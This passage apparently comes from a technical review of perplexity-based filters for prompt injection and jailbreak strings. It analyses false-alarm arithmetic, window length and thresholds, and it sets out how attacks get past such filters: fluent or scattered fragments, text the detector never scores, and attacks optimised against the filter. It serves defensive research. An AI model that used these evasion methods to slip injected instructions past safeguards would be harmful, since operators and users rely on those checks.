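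One of the three attack methods, Beam Search, adds random-looking tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that make the attack more likely to work. The filter caught most of these attacks:

| Model the attack was optimised on | Model under attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
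| Gemma 2 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 0.56% |

The other two methods, Actor-Critic and TAP, use a language model to write and revise the planted instructions. The filter detected none of their attacks on either Gemini model at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. These attacks are ordinary sentences, so surprisal doesn't peak in any window.

Shi and colleagues also tried several window lengths and found that 20 tokens worked best. Windows of that length detected 81 per cent of attacks with no false alarms and 90.5 per cent at a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. They don't say which model these attacks targeted, so these rates may be higher than those in the table because the attacks were different, not because of the windows.

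A 20-token window performed worst in the CPD benchmark, and Jain and colleagues preferred 10 tokens. Longer runs of random tokens would favour a longer window here, as would emails with many web addresses and names, which raise the scores of short windows. These results suggest that operators should choose the window length using their own data.

The samples were probably small. Gemini 1.5 Pro's unrounded detection rate of 68.75 per cent matches 11 detections out of 16, and 81.0 and 90.5 per cent match 17 and 19 out of 21. The table's false alarm rate of 0.56 per cent matches one false alarm in 178 emails. If the samples were this small, the differences between these detection rates could easily be due to chance.

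The filter was much less effective against attacks on the newer Gemini 2.0. In this test, the attack text was in a calendar entry. When the filter's threshold was set for a 1 per cent false positive rate, the best Beam Search attack still succeeded in 97.8 per cent of test conversations, compared with 98.6 per cent without a filter.

The contrast with Gemini 1.5 is at least partly due to different measures. A detection rate averages over all attack strings, while Shi and colleagues report the success of the single best string on Gemini 2.0. If a filter catches 12 of 16 strings, an attacker who can try them all still has four that get past it. With a filter, the best TAP attack succeeded in 99.8 per cent of conversations, and the best Actor-Critic attack in 65.4 per cent, down from 96.8 per cent without one.

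Shi and colleagues then optimised the attacks with the filter in place. The best success rate rose to 75 per cent for Actor-Critic but fell to 68 per cent for Beam Search and 62 per cent for TAP. Because the earlier Beam Search and TAP strings worked better, the researchers suspect that a defence can make attacks harder to find while remaining vulnerable to them. An evaluation therefore needs to include attacks made both with and without knowledge of the filter.

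### The missing experiment on filler

The most direct test of dilution would keep the fragment fixed, vary the amount of filler and compare whole-text perplexity with the local scores at each length. No published study appears to have run this test, though several have run similar ones with other detectors.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) has the most similar design. It placed attack text in the middle of email extracts of 20 to 2,000 words, with 500 attacks and 500 harmless extracts at each of seven lengths. Its detector, DeFuse, scores a 15-token window every five tokens and keeps the highest score. However, it uses a trained encoder, a model that converts text into numerical features, rather than perplexity to produce the scores.

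AUROC barely changed, falling from 1.000 at 20 words to 0.998 at 2,000. But with a fixed threshold, the false positive rate reached 100 per cent at 2,000 words, and F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.67. The same should happen with windowed perplexity, because longer harmless texts contain more windows, although the size of the effect may differ.

*LongPIBench* (2026) embedded the same attack on automated paper reviewing in an abstract, an abstract with two more sections, and a full paper. As the amount of harmless text increased, the attack's success rate rose from 13 to 45 per cent against PromptLocate, a defence that looks for the injected text, and from 0 to 78 per cent against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. These rates reflect the effect of length on both the defence and the attack, so they can't be used as detection scores.

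The kind of filler can also affect detection scores. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) surrounded the same instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or meaningless padding. The coherent text lowered a trained detector's scores, while meaningless padding of the same length raised them. A perplexity experiment should therefore use several kinds of real text as filler.

*MINE* (2026) expands 694 short texts that contain injected instructions into versions of about 4,000 words, so each long text has a short counterpart. A study of perplexity could use the same pairing to control for content, with optimised fragments and more lengths.

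For example, researchers could take 200 fragments and insert each one into 0, 50, 200, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 tokens of harmless text, at the beginning, middle and end. That gives 3,600 texts and about 8 million tokens, which a small scoring model could process with little compute. Including CUSUM with several values of k would show whether CPD's standard setting fails on long inputs, as the arithmetic predicts.

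The harmless texts should have the same lengths as the attacks, so that no detector can do well just by counting tokens. Some should contain harmless insertions that also score high, such as a line of code or a quotation in another language. Harmless texts should also far outnumber attacks, because at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 harmless texts give only ten false alarms from which to set a threshold.

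Researchers would need to report detection both with one threshold for all lengths and with a separate threshold for each length, since DeFuse's results differ so much between the two. They should also check whether each fragment still influences the target model at every length. If a fragment no longer influences the model in a 10,000-token document, failing to detect it matters much less.

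## How many false alarms does local scoring cause?

A windowed check is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer text, because any of its windows can exceed the threshold. Suppose that a share p of harmless windows exceeds the threshold and that windows are independent. The share of harmless texts with N windows that the detector flags is then:

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If 0.1 per cent of harmless windows exceed the threshold, the detector flags about 10 per cent of texts with 100 windows and 63 per cent of texts with 1,000. Solving for p gives the rate per window that keeps the rate per text at a chosen level α:

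p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N), or roughly α/N

The table applies both formulas to separate 10-token windows. The last column shows the required threshold, assuming surprisals are normally distributed with the running example's mean and standard deviation of 3 nats.

| Length of text (tokens) | Windows | Harmless texts flagged if p is 0.1% | Rate per window that keeps this at 1% | Threshold for a window's mean (nats) |
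|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 100,000 | 7.0 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 7.5 |

If surprisals are normally distributed, a text a thousand times longer needs a threshold only 1.6 nats higher to avoid false alarms, and the fragment at 9 nats still exceeds that threshold.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* applies the same formula to its own window classifier. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows, so a false positive rate of 1 per cent per window becomes 98 per cent per document. *WaterSeeker* (2024) faces the same problem when searching for watermarked passages, which carry a statistical signature from the program that generated them. It sets the false positive rate at one in a million per window. Its windows are not independent because they overlap, so it uses simulation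 to check the rate for whole documents.

### Where harmless surprise comes from

Real text has many more extreme surprisals than a normal distribution would produce, and a single typo can cause one. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad" and 1,044.97 for "This film is goodd". If GPT-2 leaves the first token unscored and splits "goodd" into "good" and "d", the extra letter has a surprisal of about 13 nats, while changing "good" to "bad" adds only 1.7 nats even though it reverses the meaning.

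Rare surnames, product numbers and unusual abbreviations can have a similar effect. One such token barely raises the mean of a 10-token window, but three at 13 nats among seven at 3 nats raise the mean to 6 nats. That is about as high as the highest window mean in 2,000 tokens of normally distributed surprisals. Someone typing carelessly on a phone could easily produce such a window.

Other harmless text is surprising for many tokens in a row, including code, postal addresses, tables of numbers and passages that switch language. Random strings, such as access keys and the codes in password-reset links, are the hardest case because no scoring model can predict them. A random 256-bit key has an expected total surprisal of at least 177 nats, almost the same as the 180 nats of the running example's fragment. In Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, the key takes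 about 43 characters, so at two characters per token it would also be about as long as the fragment.

Some harmless documents have high perplexity even when it is averaged over the whole text. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, the 495 clean general-knowledge passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 but a standard deviation of 101.1. A single passage with a perplexity of about 2,300 could produce that spread. The highest-scoring window in such a passage must score at least as high as the whole passage.

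Because of these extremes, a low false positive rate requires a much higher threshold. Suppose one harmless window in 1,000 exceeds 5.9 nats, as in the table, but each additional nat only halves the number of harmless windows above the threshold. A rate of one in a million would then require a threshold of 15.9 nats, far above the fragment's score.

Clustering reduces the number of texts falsely flagged. If windows above the threshold come in groups of five, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per window flags about 18 per cent of texts with 1,000 windows, compared with 63 per cent if the windows were independent. But the false alarms then repeatedly affect the same kinds of text, and probably the same users, such as programmers and people who write in several languages.

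A whole-text average can stay within normal limits despite many isolated surprising tokens. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) tested this with a filter that scores documents by how common their tokens are, not by perplexity. The experiment inserted made-up rare terms, each two tokens long, into 1,000 ordinary texts of 512 tokens. With six terms inserted, none of the texts fell outside the filter's limits. With eight, 9 per cent did, and with nine, a third did. The averaging that hides an anomalous fragment also keeps a technical document with a few rare terms from being flagged, and local scoring removes much of that protection.

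### Measured false positive rates

The next table shows the percentage of everyday instructions that passed the two filters of Jain and colleagues, by scoring model.

| Scoring model | Whole-text filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88.9 | 85.2 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| Guanaco | 94.3 | 83.9 |
| ChatGLM | 95.7 | 97.5 |
| MPT-Chat | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| Average | 93.7 | 91.1 |

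Scoring in windows caused more false alarms than scoring the whole text on three models and slightly fewer on two. Some of this variation probably comes from the threshold rule, which let one unusual request in AdvBench set each threshold. Jain and colleagues conclude that dropping one in ten harmless queries would be "untenable".

The false positive rate would be much higher for longer texts. If the average instruction filled five windows, the windowed filter's average false positive rate of 8.9 per cent would imply a rate of about 1.8 per cent per window. At that rate, the filter would flag 98 per cent of harmless 2,000-token documents, which have 200 windows each. This is a rough extrapolation because it assumes that windows are independent and that the documents resemble everyday instructions.

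No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often windowed perplexity flags long harmless documents or production traffic. The closest figures come from related systems. Yu and colleagues calibrated their complete system for a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent. It slightly exceeded that limit, flagging 1.2 per cent of 5,754 new honest texts, but these texts came from the same product categories and web topics as the calibration data.

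*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher false-alarm rate for web documents. A whole-text GPT-2 filter was calibrated on 120 harmless documents, then flagged 252 of 5,544 harmless documents (4.5 per cent) and 15 of 616 manipulated ones (2.4 per cent). The low detection rate is unsurprising because the manipulated documents were fluent rewrites. About 94 per cent of the alarms were false, even though one document in ten was manipulated.

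The test reused the same nine harmless documents per query for each of seven attack methods, so it included only about 792 different harmless documents. The filter flagged about 36 of them.

### Raising the threshold for longer texts

An operator could use the formula for p to set a separate threshold for each length. However, a rate of one in 100,000 windows is hard to estimate, because 100,000 harmless windows would contain only about one false alarm. It is simpler to collect harmless texts of similar length, find the highest window score in each, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. This also accounts for clustering and overlap without a formula.

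Setting a separate threshold for each length group makes the check less sensitive in long texts, while short texts keep their lower threshold. Filler regains some of its effect because it moves the text into a group with a higher threshold. The loss of sensitivity is small when surprisals are normally distributed, as the first table shows, but with more extreme values the threshold may rise above the fragment's score.

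A strict limit on false alarms can also reduce detections among texts of similar length. *SearchInject* (2026) describes a trained classifier that keeps manipulated pages out of search results. With its threshold set to quarantine at most 0.5 per cent of clean results in the calibration data, the classifier caught 80.4 per cent of the manipulated pages in the same data. The paper adds that this way of choosing a threshold does not guarantee the 0.5 per cent limit on new samples.

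### Comparing text with its own kind

A detector can also measure surprise relative to the rest of the document. It could, for example, subtract the document's median surprisal so that medical notes do not cause an alarm just because they are hard to predict.

This makes a fragment harder to find in documents that are already surprising. If ordinary tokens in the medical notes average 5 nats, a fragment at 9 nats is only 4 nats above the baseline, compared with 6 in the running example. For a 10-token window, that is 4.2 standard deviations. Keeping false alarms at 1 per cent over 1,000 windows requires a threshold of about 4.3 standard deviations, so the detector would miss the fragment about half the time if only one window covered it. Very short messages have too few tokens for a reliable baseline, and if a fragment makes up most of a message, the baseline comes mostly from the fragment's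 own tokens.

A document baseline also doesn't prevent false alarms from a single line of code in an otherwise plain email. To avoid these, the detector has to identify the type of content in each passage and use a threshold for that type. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes measuring the average number of characters per token, which takes little compute and could help. Tokenisers split unfamiliar strings into short pieces, which lowers the average. One 613-character English passage took 128 tokens, but 294 after a simple letter-substitution cipher.

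This measure separated ordinary English prompts from encoded ones with at least 99.7 per cent accuracy on four tokenisers. Perplexity from three small models did not separate them clearly. The measure worked much less well on Chinese and Arabic, so Zychlinski and Kainan added a second tokeniser to recognise such scripts first. They did not test encoded text in those scripts. They also showed the measure in a sliding 5-token window, but on only one example, and gave no false positive rate for long documents.

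Sorting text by type reduces false alarms only if some types get a higher threshold. For example, a fragment in a code block would then need a higher score to cause an alarm than a fragment in prose.

### Requiring sustained surprise

An operator can require two neighbouring windows to exceed the threshold before raising an alarm. If windows were independent and each had a 0.3 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, both would exceed it in about one pair in 100,000. With normally distributed surprisals, the operator could then lower the threshold from 7.0 nats to 5.6.

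This makes short fragments easier to miss. A 10-token fragment that exactly fills one window raises its mean to 9 nats, but the windows on either side stay at 3, so there is no alarm. The running example's 20-token fragment still raises at least two adjacent windows to 6 nats or more, whatever its alignment. Khachaturov and Mullins's default setting makes a similar trade-off by ignoring a flagged segment between two unflagged ones.

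CUSUM with a positive slack applies the same idea without fixed windows. Both methods work well at preventing false alarms from typing errors and rare names. They do little to prevent those from access keys, code or long quotations in another language, where the surprise lasts as long as it does in an attack. High windows also tend to occur next to each other in such text, so the real rate of false pairs will be higher than calculated.

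### What to do with an alarm

Suppose an email service scans a million emails a day, each with 100 windows, and 100 of the emails contain a fragment. The next table compares three designs using invented detection rates. In the third, a stronger classifier runs only on the flagged emails, and it classifies 95 per cent of the attacks and 2 per cent of the harmless emails it receives as attacks.

| Design | Attacks flagged | Harmless emails flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
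|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold that 0.1% of harmless windows exceed | 95 | about 95,000 | 99.9% |
| Threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails | 90 | about 10,000 | 99.1% |
| The same threshold, followed by the classifier | 86 | about 200 | 70% |

Without the classifier, half the alarms from a detector that catches 90 of the attacks would be real only if it flagged at most one harmless email in 11,000, or roughly one harmless window in a million.

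With the second stage, four more attacks go undetected here, because an attack has to trigger both detectors. The 2 per cent figure is probably too low, since only the strangest harmless emails reach the classifier. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of them, 96 per cent of the final alarms would be false.

An operator should therefore calibrate the classifier on harmless texts that the first stage has flagged. *Confidently Wrong* found that one classifier, ProtectAI-v2, had a high false positive rate on harmless documents when its threshold was set on prompts typed directly by users rather than on documents.

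Classifiers can also miss attacks that differ from their training data. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* tested three published classifiers on planted instructions that take effect only when a later condition is met. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, they caught at most 52.7 per cent of these instructions. The instructions were readable, so the figure does not apply directly to optimised strings. But a second stage with that detection rate would catch only 47 of the 90 attacks in the example.

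A milder response also reduces the harm from false alarms. Jain and colleagues suggest applying other defences to flagged prompts instead of discarding them, for example by having a language model paraphrase them. A harmless user then gets an answer to a slightly reworded question. However, paraphrasing can make the answer worse, and an attack that survives the rewording still reaches the model.

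Yu and colleagues move flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking and record which check raised the alarm, so a seller can appeal. On a subset of 120 queries, their system pushed 0.6 per cent of honest items out of the top three, while paraphrasing or shortening every listing displaced 4.0 to 4.5 per cent. Acting only on flagged text spares most honest sellers, but it does nothing about attacks the detector misses.

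## What still gets past a detector that scores every window?

Scoring every window stops filler from hiding a fragment in an average, but the detector still misses the fragment if no window scores high. This happens if the fragment reads like ordinary prose, if its tokens are scattered, if it lies in text the detector never scores, or if the scoring model assigns it a high probability. The table shows which scores each cause affects.

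| Cause | Windowed perplexity | Maximum surprisal | CUSUM with positive slack | Counts of surprising tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent fragment | Usually fails | Fails | Usually fails | Fails |
| Scattered tokens | Usually fails | Unaffected | Usually fails | Unaffected |
| Text the detector doesn't score | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fragment the scoring model finds probable | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

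### Fluent fragments

Scoring every window can still miss a fluent fragment, because its surprisal is about the same as that of the text around it. This differs from dilution, where the fragment has high perplexity once the filler is removed. The running example's 20 tokens, scored alone, have a perplexity of about 8,100, whereas a fluent fragment scored alone still looks like ordinary prose. An operator can therefore diagnose a missed attack by scoring the fragment by itself. If the score is high, a better way of dividing the text could have caught it; otherwise, smaller windows won't help.

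In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) tested a detector with a 10-token window that moves one token at a time. They set the threshold so that three of 600 harmless prompts (0.5 per cent) exceeded it. Their attack rewords the harmful request instead of adding a string to it. Across 159 requests, the detector flagged the reworded versions about as rarely as the originals. The originals are the right comparison because a perplexity check isn't meant to flag a plainly worded request, however harmful.

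The same experiment also supports windowed scoring. Mura and colleagues' detector easily caught most of the earlier attacks, even though some of them keep the average perplexity low by wrapping the request in a long, readable template.

Most of the short suffixes in Li and Liu's *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) have a perplexity 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than GCG's, so their mean surprisal is 6.9 to 9.2 nats lower. The fragment in the running example averages 9 nats, and lowering that by even 6.9 would leave 2.1, which is below the filler's 3. A published perplexity filter reduced the success rate of these suffixes only from 76.9 to 76.0 per cent, but reduced GCG's from 64.7 to 1.0 per cent. Because the suffixes have low perplexity, scoring them separately from the request would probably catch few more.

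The drop of 0.9 points may understate how many suffixes the filter caught. Li and Liu counted a request as a success if any of eight suffixes worked, so the filter could have stopped several of the eight without changing the result.

A planted document can also be fluent throughout. Whole-text perplexity couldn't reliably separate the planted documents in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* from clean ones. The planted documents had very uniform perplexities, averaging 12.2 on NQ (standard deviation 2.1) and 11.4 on FiQA (standard deviation 1.9). The study scored only whole documents, but scoring windows would probably have revealed few peaks because a language model wrote the planted text.

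Checks that consider content did somewhat better. The planted documents were meant to make a system give vague answers, and on NQ they succeeded for 91 per cent of questions. Chain-of-Verification, which has the system check the retrieved evidence, lowered this to 62 per cent. On FiQA, Self-RAG, a model trained to criticise its own answers, lowered the rate from 95 to 68 per cent. But outright refusals and similarly useless answers rose from 0 to 24 per cent, so most of the improvement came from replacing vague answers with other unhelpful ones.

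A fragment that is only slightly unusual can still be detected if it is long enough. Suppose a fragment averages 4.5 nats per token in text that averages 3, with the usual standard deviation of 3. A 10-token window inside it rises by only 1.6 standard deviations, and many ordinary windows in a long text rise that much by chance. But if the fragment is 100 tokens long, a window covering it rises by 5.0 standard deviations, above the threshold of 3.9 for a scan of all window lengths in a 2,000-token text. A CUSUM with a slack of 0.25, half the per-token rise in standard deviations, could also find it. Detecting such a small rise makes the check more sensitive to genre, because the assumed spread of half a nat between ordinary documents is a third of the signal.

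### Scattered tokens

If the running example's 20 anomalous tokens are spread evenly over a 2,000-token text, one appears every 100 tokens, so a 10-token window contains at most one. A window with one token at 9 nats and nine at 3 has a mean of 3.6 nats. This is 0.6 nats above the filler, a difference smaller than the window's noise of 0.95 nats.

Running sums have the same problem. With a slack of 1, a scattered token typically adds 1 to the CUSUM, and the next ordinary token subtracts it. Hu and colleagues' labelling method is even stricter. With its default settings, an isolated token in the middle of a text would have to exceed the slack by 40 nats.

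An attack may still work when its tokens are scattered through a document. In tests by Chang and colleagues, documents with scattered tokens reached the top five search results more than 80 per cent of the time with five embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching, but only 6 per cent of the time with OpenAI's.

Maximum surprisal and tail counts ignore position, so scattering the anomalous tokens doesn't change either measure. The cut-off for a tail count is hard to choose, though, because a low one includes many ordinary tokens and a high one excludes most of the anomalous ones.

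Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, avoid this choice by trying every cut-off. They took the name and the basic idea from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5 per cent level, until a senior colleague explained that chance alone would produce 12.5.

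To apply the method to text, an operator first converts each token's surprisal to a p-value, the share of harmless tokens that are at least as surprising. In harmless text, about 1 per cent of tokens then have a p-value of 0.01 or less, about 2 per cent have one of 0.02 or less, and so on. Higher criticism measures the largest excess over these expected shares, relative to chance variation:

higher criticism = max over 0 < t ≤ α₀ of √n [F(t) − t] / √(t(1 − t))

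Here n is the number of tokens, F(t) is the share of them with a p-value of at most t, and α₀ is the highest level the operator wants to consider. For the psychologist's tests at t = 0.05, the expression is −0.4, so there was no excess of small p-values. Tukey suggested that a value of 2 or more at that level would be meaningful.

Donoho and Jin proved that, for very large samples of independent, normally distributed values, higher criticism detects anomalies whenever an ideal test could, even one given their number and size in advance. The maximum does as well only when there are no more than about n^(1/4) anomalies among n values, which is about 7 in a text of 2,000 tokens. When there are between 7 and 45 anomalous tokens (45 is about the square root of 2,000), higher criticism can detect smaller rises than the maximum can. With 20 scattered tokens, the advantage is modest, since the smallest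 rise detectable in theory is 3.8 nats for higher criticism and 4.4 for the maximum.

Donoho and Jin also found that the best evidence often comes from values more extreme than the anomalies' average. The next table shows this for 20 scattered tokens in a text of 2,000, assuming normally distributed surprisals.

| Cut-off (nats) | Ordinary tokens above it | Extra tokens due to the attack | Signal (standard deviations) |
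|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| 10.5 | 12 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 13.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

At a cut-off of 12 nats, the attack more than doubles the expected count. But the signal never exceeds about 2, and the highest value over all cut-offs in harmless text is typically about √(2 ln ln n), which is also 2.0 here. Higher criticism would therefore often miss these 20 tokens. With 60 scattered tokens, the signal reaches almost 6 and should be clear.

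Higher criticism doesn't require normally distributed data, and it also reaches the theoretical limit in many other settings, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021). But it assumes that the distribution of harmless values is known (*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, 2013). *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes tests for an unknown symmetric distribution, but surprisals are far from symmetric.

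An operator can estimate the distribution from harmless messages, but the distribution varies between genres. If every token in a document is half a nat more surprising than in the calibration data, about 21 additional tokens exceed 9 nats, more than twice as many as the attack adds.

Correcting each token's score for its context could help more than a better way of counting high scores. Suppose subtracting entropy from each score reduced the standard deviation of ordinary tokens from 3 nats to 2 and left the gap of 6 nats unchanged. With a cut-off three standard deviations above the mean, the signal from the 20 scattered tokens would rise from 1.9 to 6.1. This gain is only a calculation, because none of the detectors described so far combines such a correction with higher criticism.

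### Text the detector never scores

The detector in SCI-Defense scores only the first 1,024 tokens. In a 10,000-token document that is about a tenth of the text, so the detector misses a fragment at a random position about 90 per cent of the time. NVIDIA's rule checks the beginning and end of a message, so it also skips the middle of a long one.

Overlapping blocks solve this with a moderate amount of extra computation. With 1,024-token blocks that overlap by half, the scoring model runs 19 times on a 10,000-token document and processes about twice as many tokens as the document contains.

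A detector that drops incomplete windows can miss the end of a message, which is where optimised suffixes usually are. For example, if it splits an 87-token text into non-overlapping 10-token windows, it leaves the last seven tokens unscored. Scoring each window in isolation may also leave the first token of every window unscored, because no token comes before it. With 10-token windows, that is a tenth of the text.

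The detector may also check different text from what the main model receives. For example, a system might check the user's message and then open an attachment or fetch a web page. Operators should run the check on the final input, after the system has added retrieved text and processed the formatting. They should also record which tokens the detector scored, so that they treat the rest as unchecked rather than harmless.

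### Fragments the scoring model finds probable

Meaningless text can have low perplexity, as the repeated punctuation marks in Alon and Kamfonas's data do. The same string can also have high perplexity under one scoring model and low perplexity under another. Mura and colleagues compared scoring models for their windowed detector and found some better suited to detection than others, so they scored text with a separate model instead of the model under attack.

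*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler scoring model, a bigram model that predicts each token from only the one before it. Its counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, forum posts and scientific papers. The model is fast, and an operator can see which pair of tokens caused an alarm.

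The filter's weaknesses are clear in other languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 requests and measured how many it rejected. The model is built from a text collection that is officially English-only.

| Language | Requests rejected |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| French | 37.7% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Japanese | 0.3% |
| Chinese | 0% |
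| Korean | 0% |

Boreiko and colleagues attribute the high rates mainly to languages with complex word forms, which English-centred tokenisers handle badly. The low rates for Chinese and Korean may be misleading, because tokenisers designed for English often split such scripts into very small pieces that recur constantly. A bigram model may therefore score the pairs as common without being able to predict the text. It would then also miss strange text in those languages, but the experiment didn't include any.

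Using two scoring models can reduce these gaps. On natural text, bigram perplexity correlated with Llama-2-7B perplexity and was generally higher. Boreiko and colleagues exclude attacks optimised only against the bigram model from this pattern, which suggests that such strings can have low perplexity under the bigram model but high perplexity under a full language model. A detector that flags text when either model's perplexity is too high would catch some of them. If each model has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the combined rate could be as high as 2 per cent.

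### What a local limit costs an attacker

An attacker who knows the detector can search for strings that stay below its threshold. Boreiko and colleagues measured how much such a threshold hinders the attacker. Their filter slides an 8-token window over the text and rejects the text if any window's bigram perplexity reaches 38,276, or 10.6 nats. The threshold is this high because a bigram model predicts text poorly, so its value isn't comparable with thresholds for full language models.

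The filter's threshold was set so that 99.9 per cent of 10 million windows of natural text would pass. The filter also passed 99.9 per cent of 27,630 short, everyday instructions from another collection, each checked as a whole prompt. But if one separate window in 1,000 exceeded the threshold, the filter would reject about 22 per cent of harmless 2,000-token texts.

None of 95 GCG suffixes passed with windows of 8 or 16 tokens. In the full attack experiments, the filter reduced the success of GCG and of an attack based on random search to almost zero when neither was adapted to it. Most of the success returned once Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to the filter. Averaged over ten models, the adapted random search succeeded for 82 per cent of requests, compared with 89 per cent without a filter. Three models account for about three-quarters of that drop. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate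 fell only from 97 to 96 per cent.

The effect was larger on Llama-2-7B, where Boreiko and colleagues also compared scoring models. The next table gives the results of the adapted random search on 50 requests.

| Filter | Successful attacks | Median compute (operations) | Compute relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.42 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Bigram perplexity in windows | 62% | 5.17 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 |
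| Llama 2 perplexity in windows | 62% | 2.34 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 |

Every string optimised to pass the windowed Llama 2 filter also passed a whole-text filter using the same model, so in this test an attacker who got past the windowed filter needed no further changes to get past the whole-text one.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues' optimiser struggled to find attacks that had low perplexity and still succeeded. The stronger search shows that this was partly a limit of the optimiser, and Boreiko and colleagues warn that such results can create a false sense of security. They make the same criticism of the Llama 2 filter, because attacks on it need more computation but succeed no less often than attacks on the bigram filter.

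The compute required is small for an attacker with one valuable target. The higher figure amounts to about 12 minutes at full speed on one A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. A sevenfold increase matters more to someone who needs a new string for every message, and it would still help an operator facing thousands of low-effort attempts.

A stricter threshold also lowers the adapted search's success rate. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that only 95 per cent of natural text would pass, the search rarely succeeded for more than 25 per cent of requests on Llama-2-7B. But if one harmless window in twenty exceeds the threshold, even a 100-token message split into 12 separate windows has a 46 per cent chance of a false alarm.
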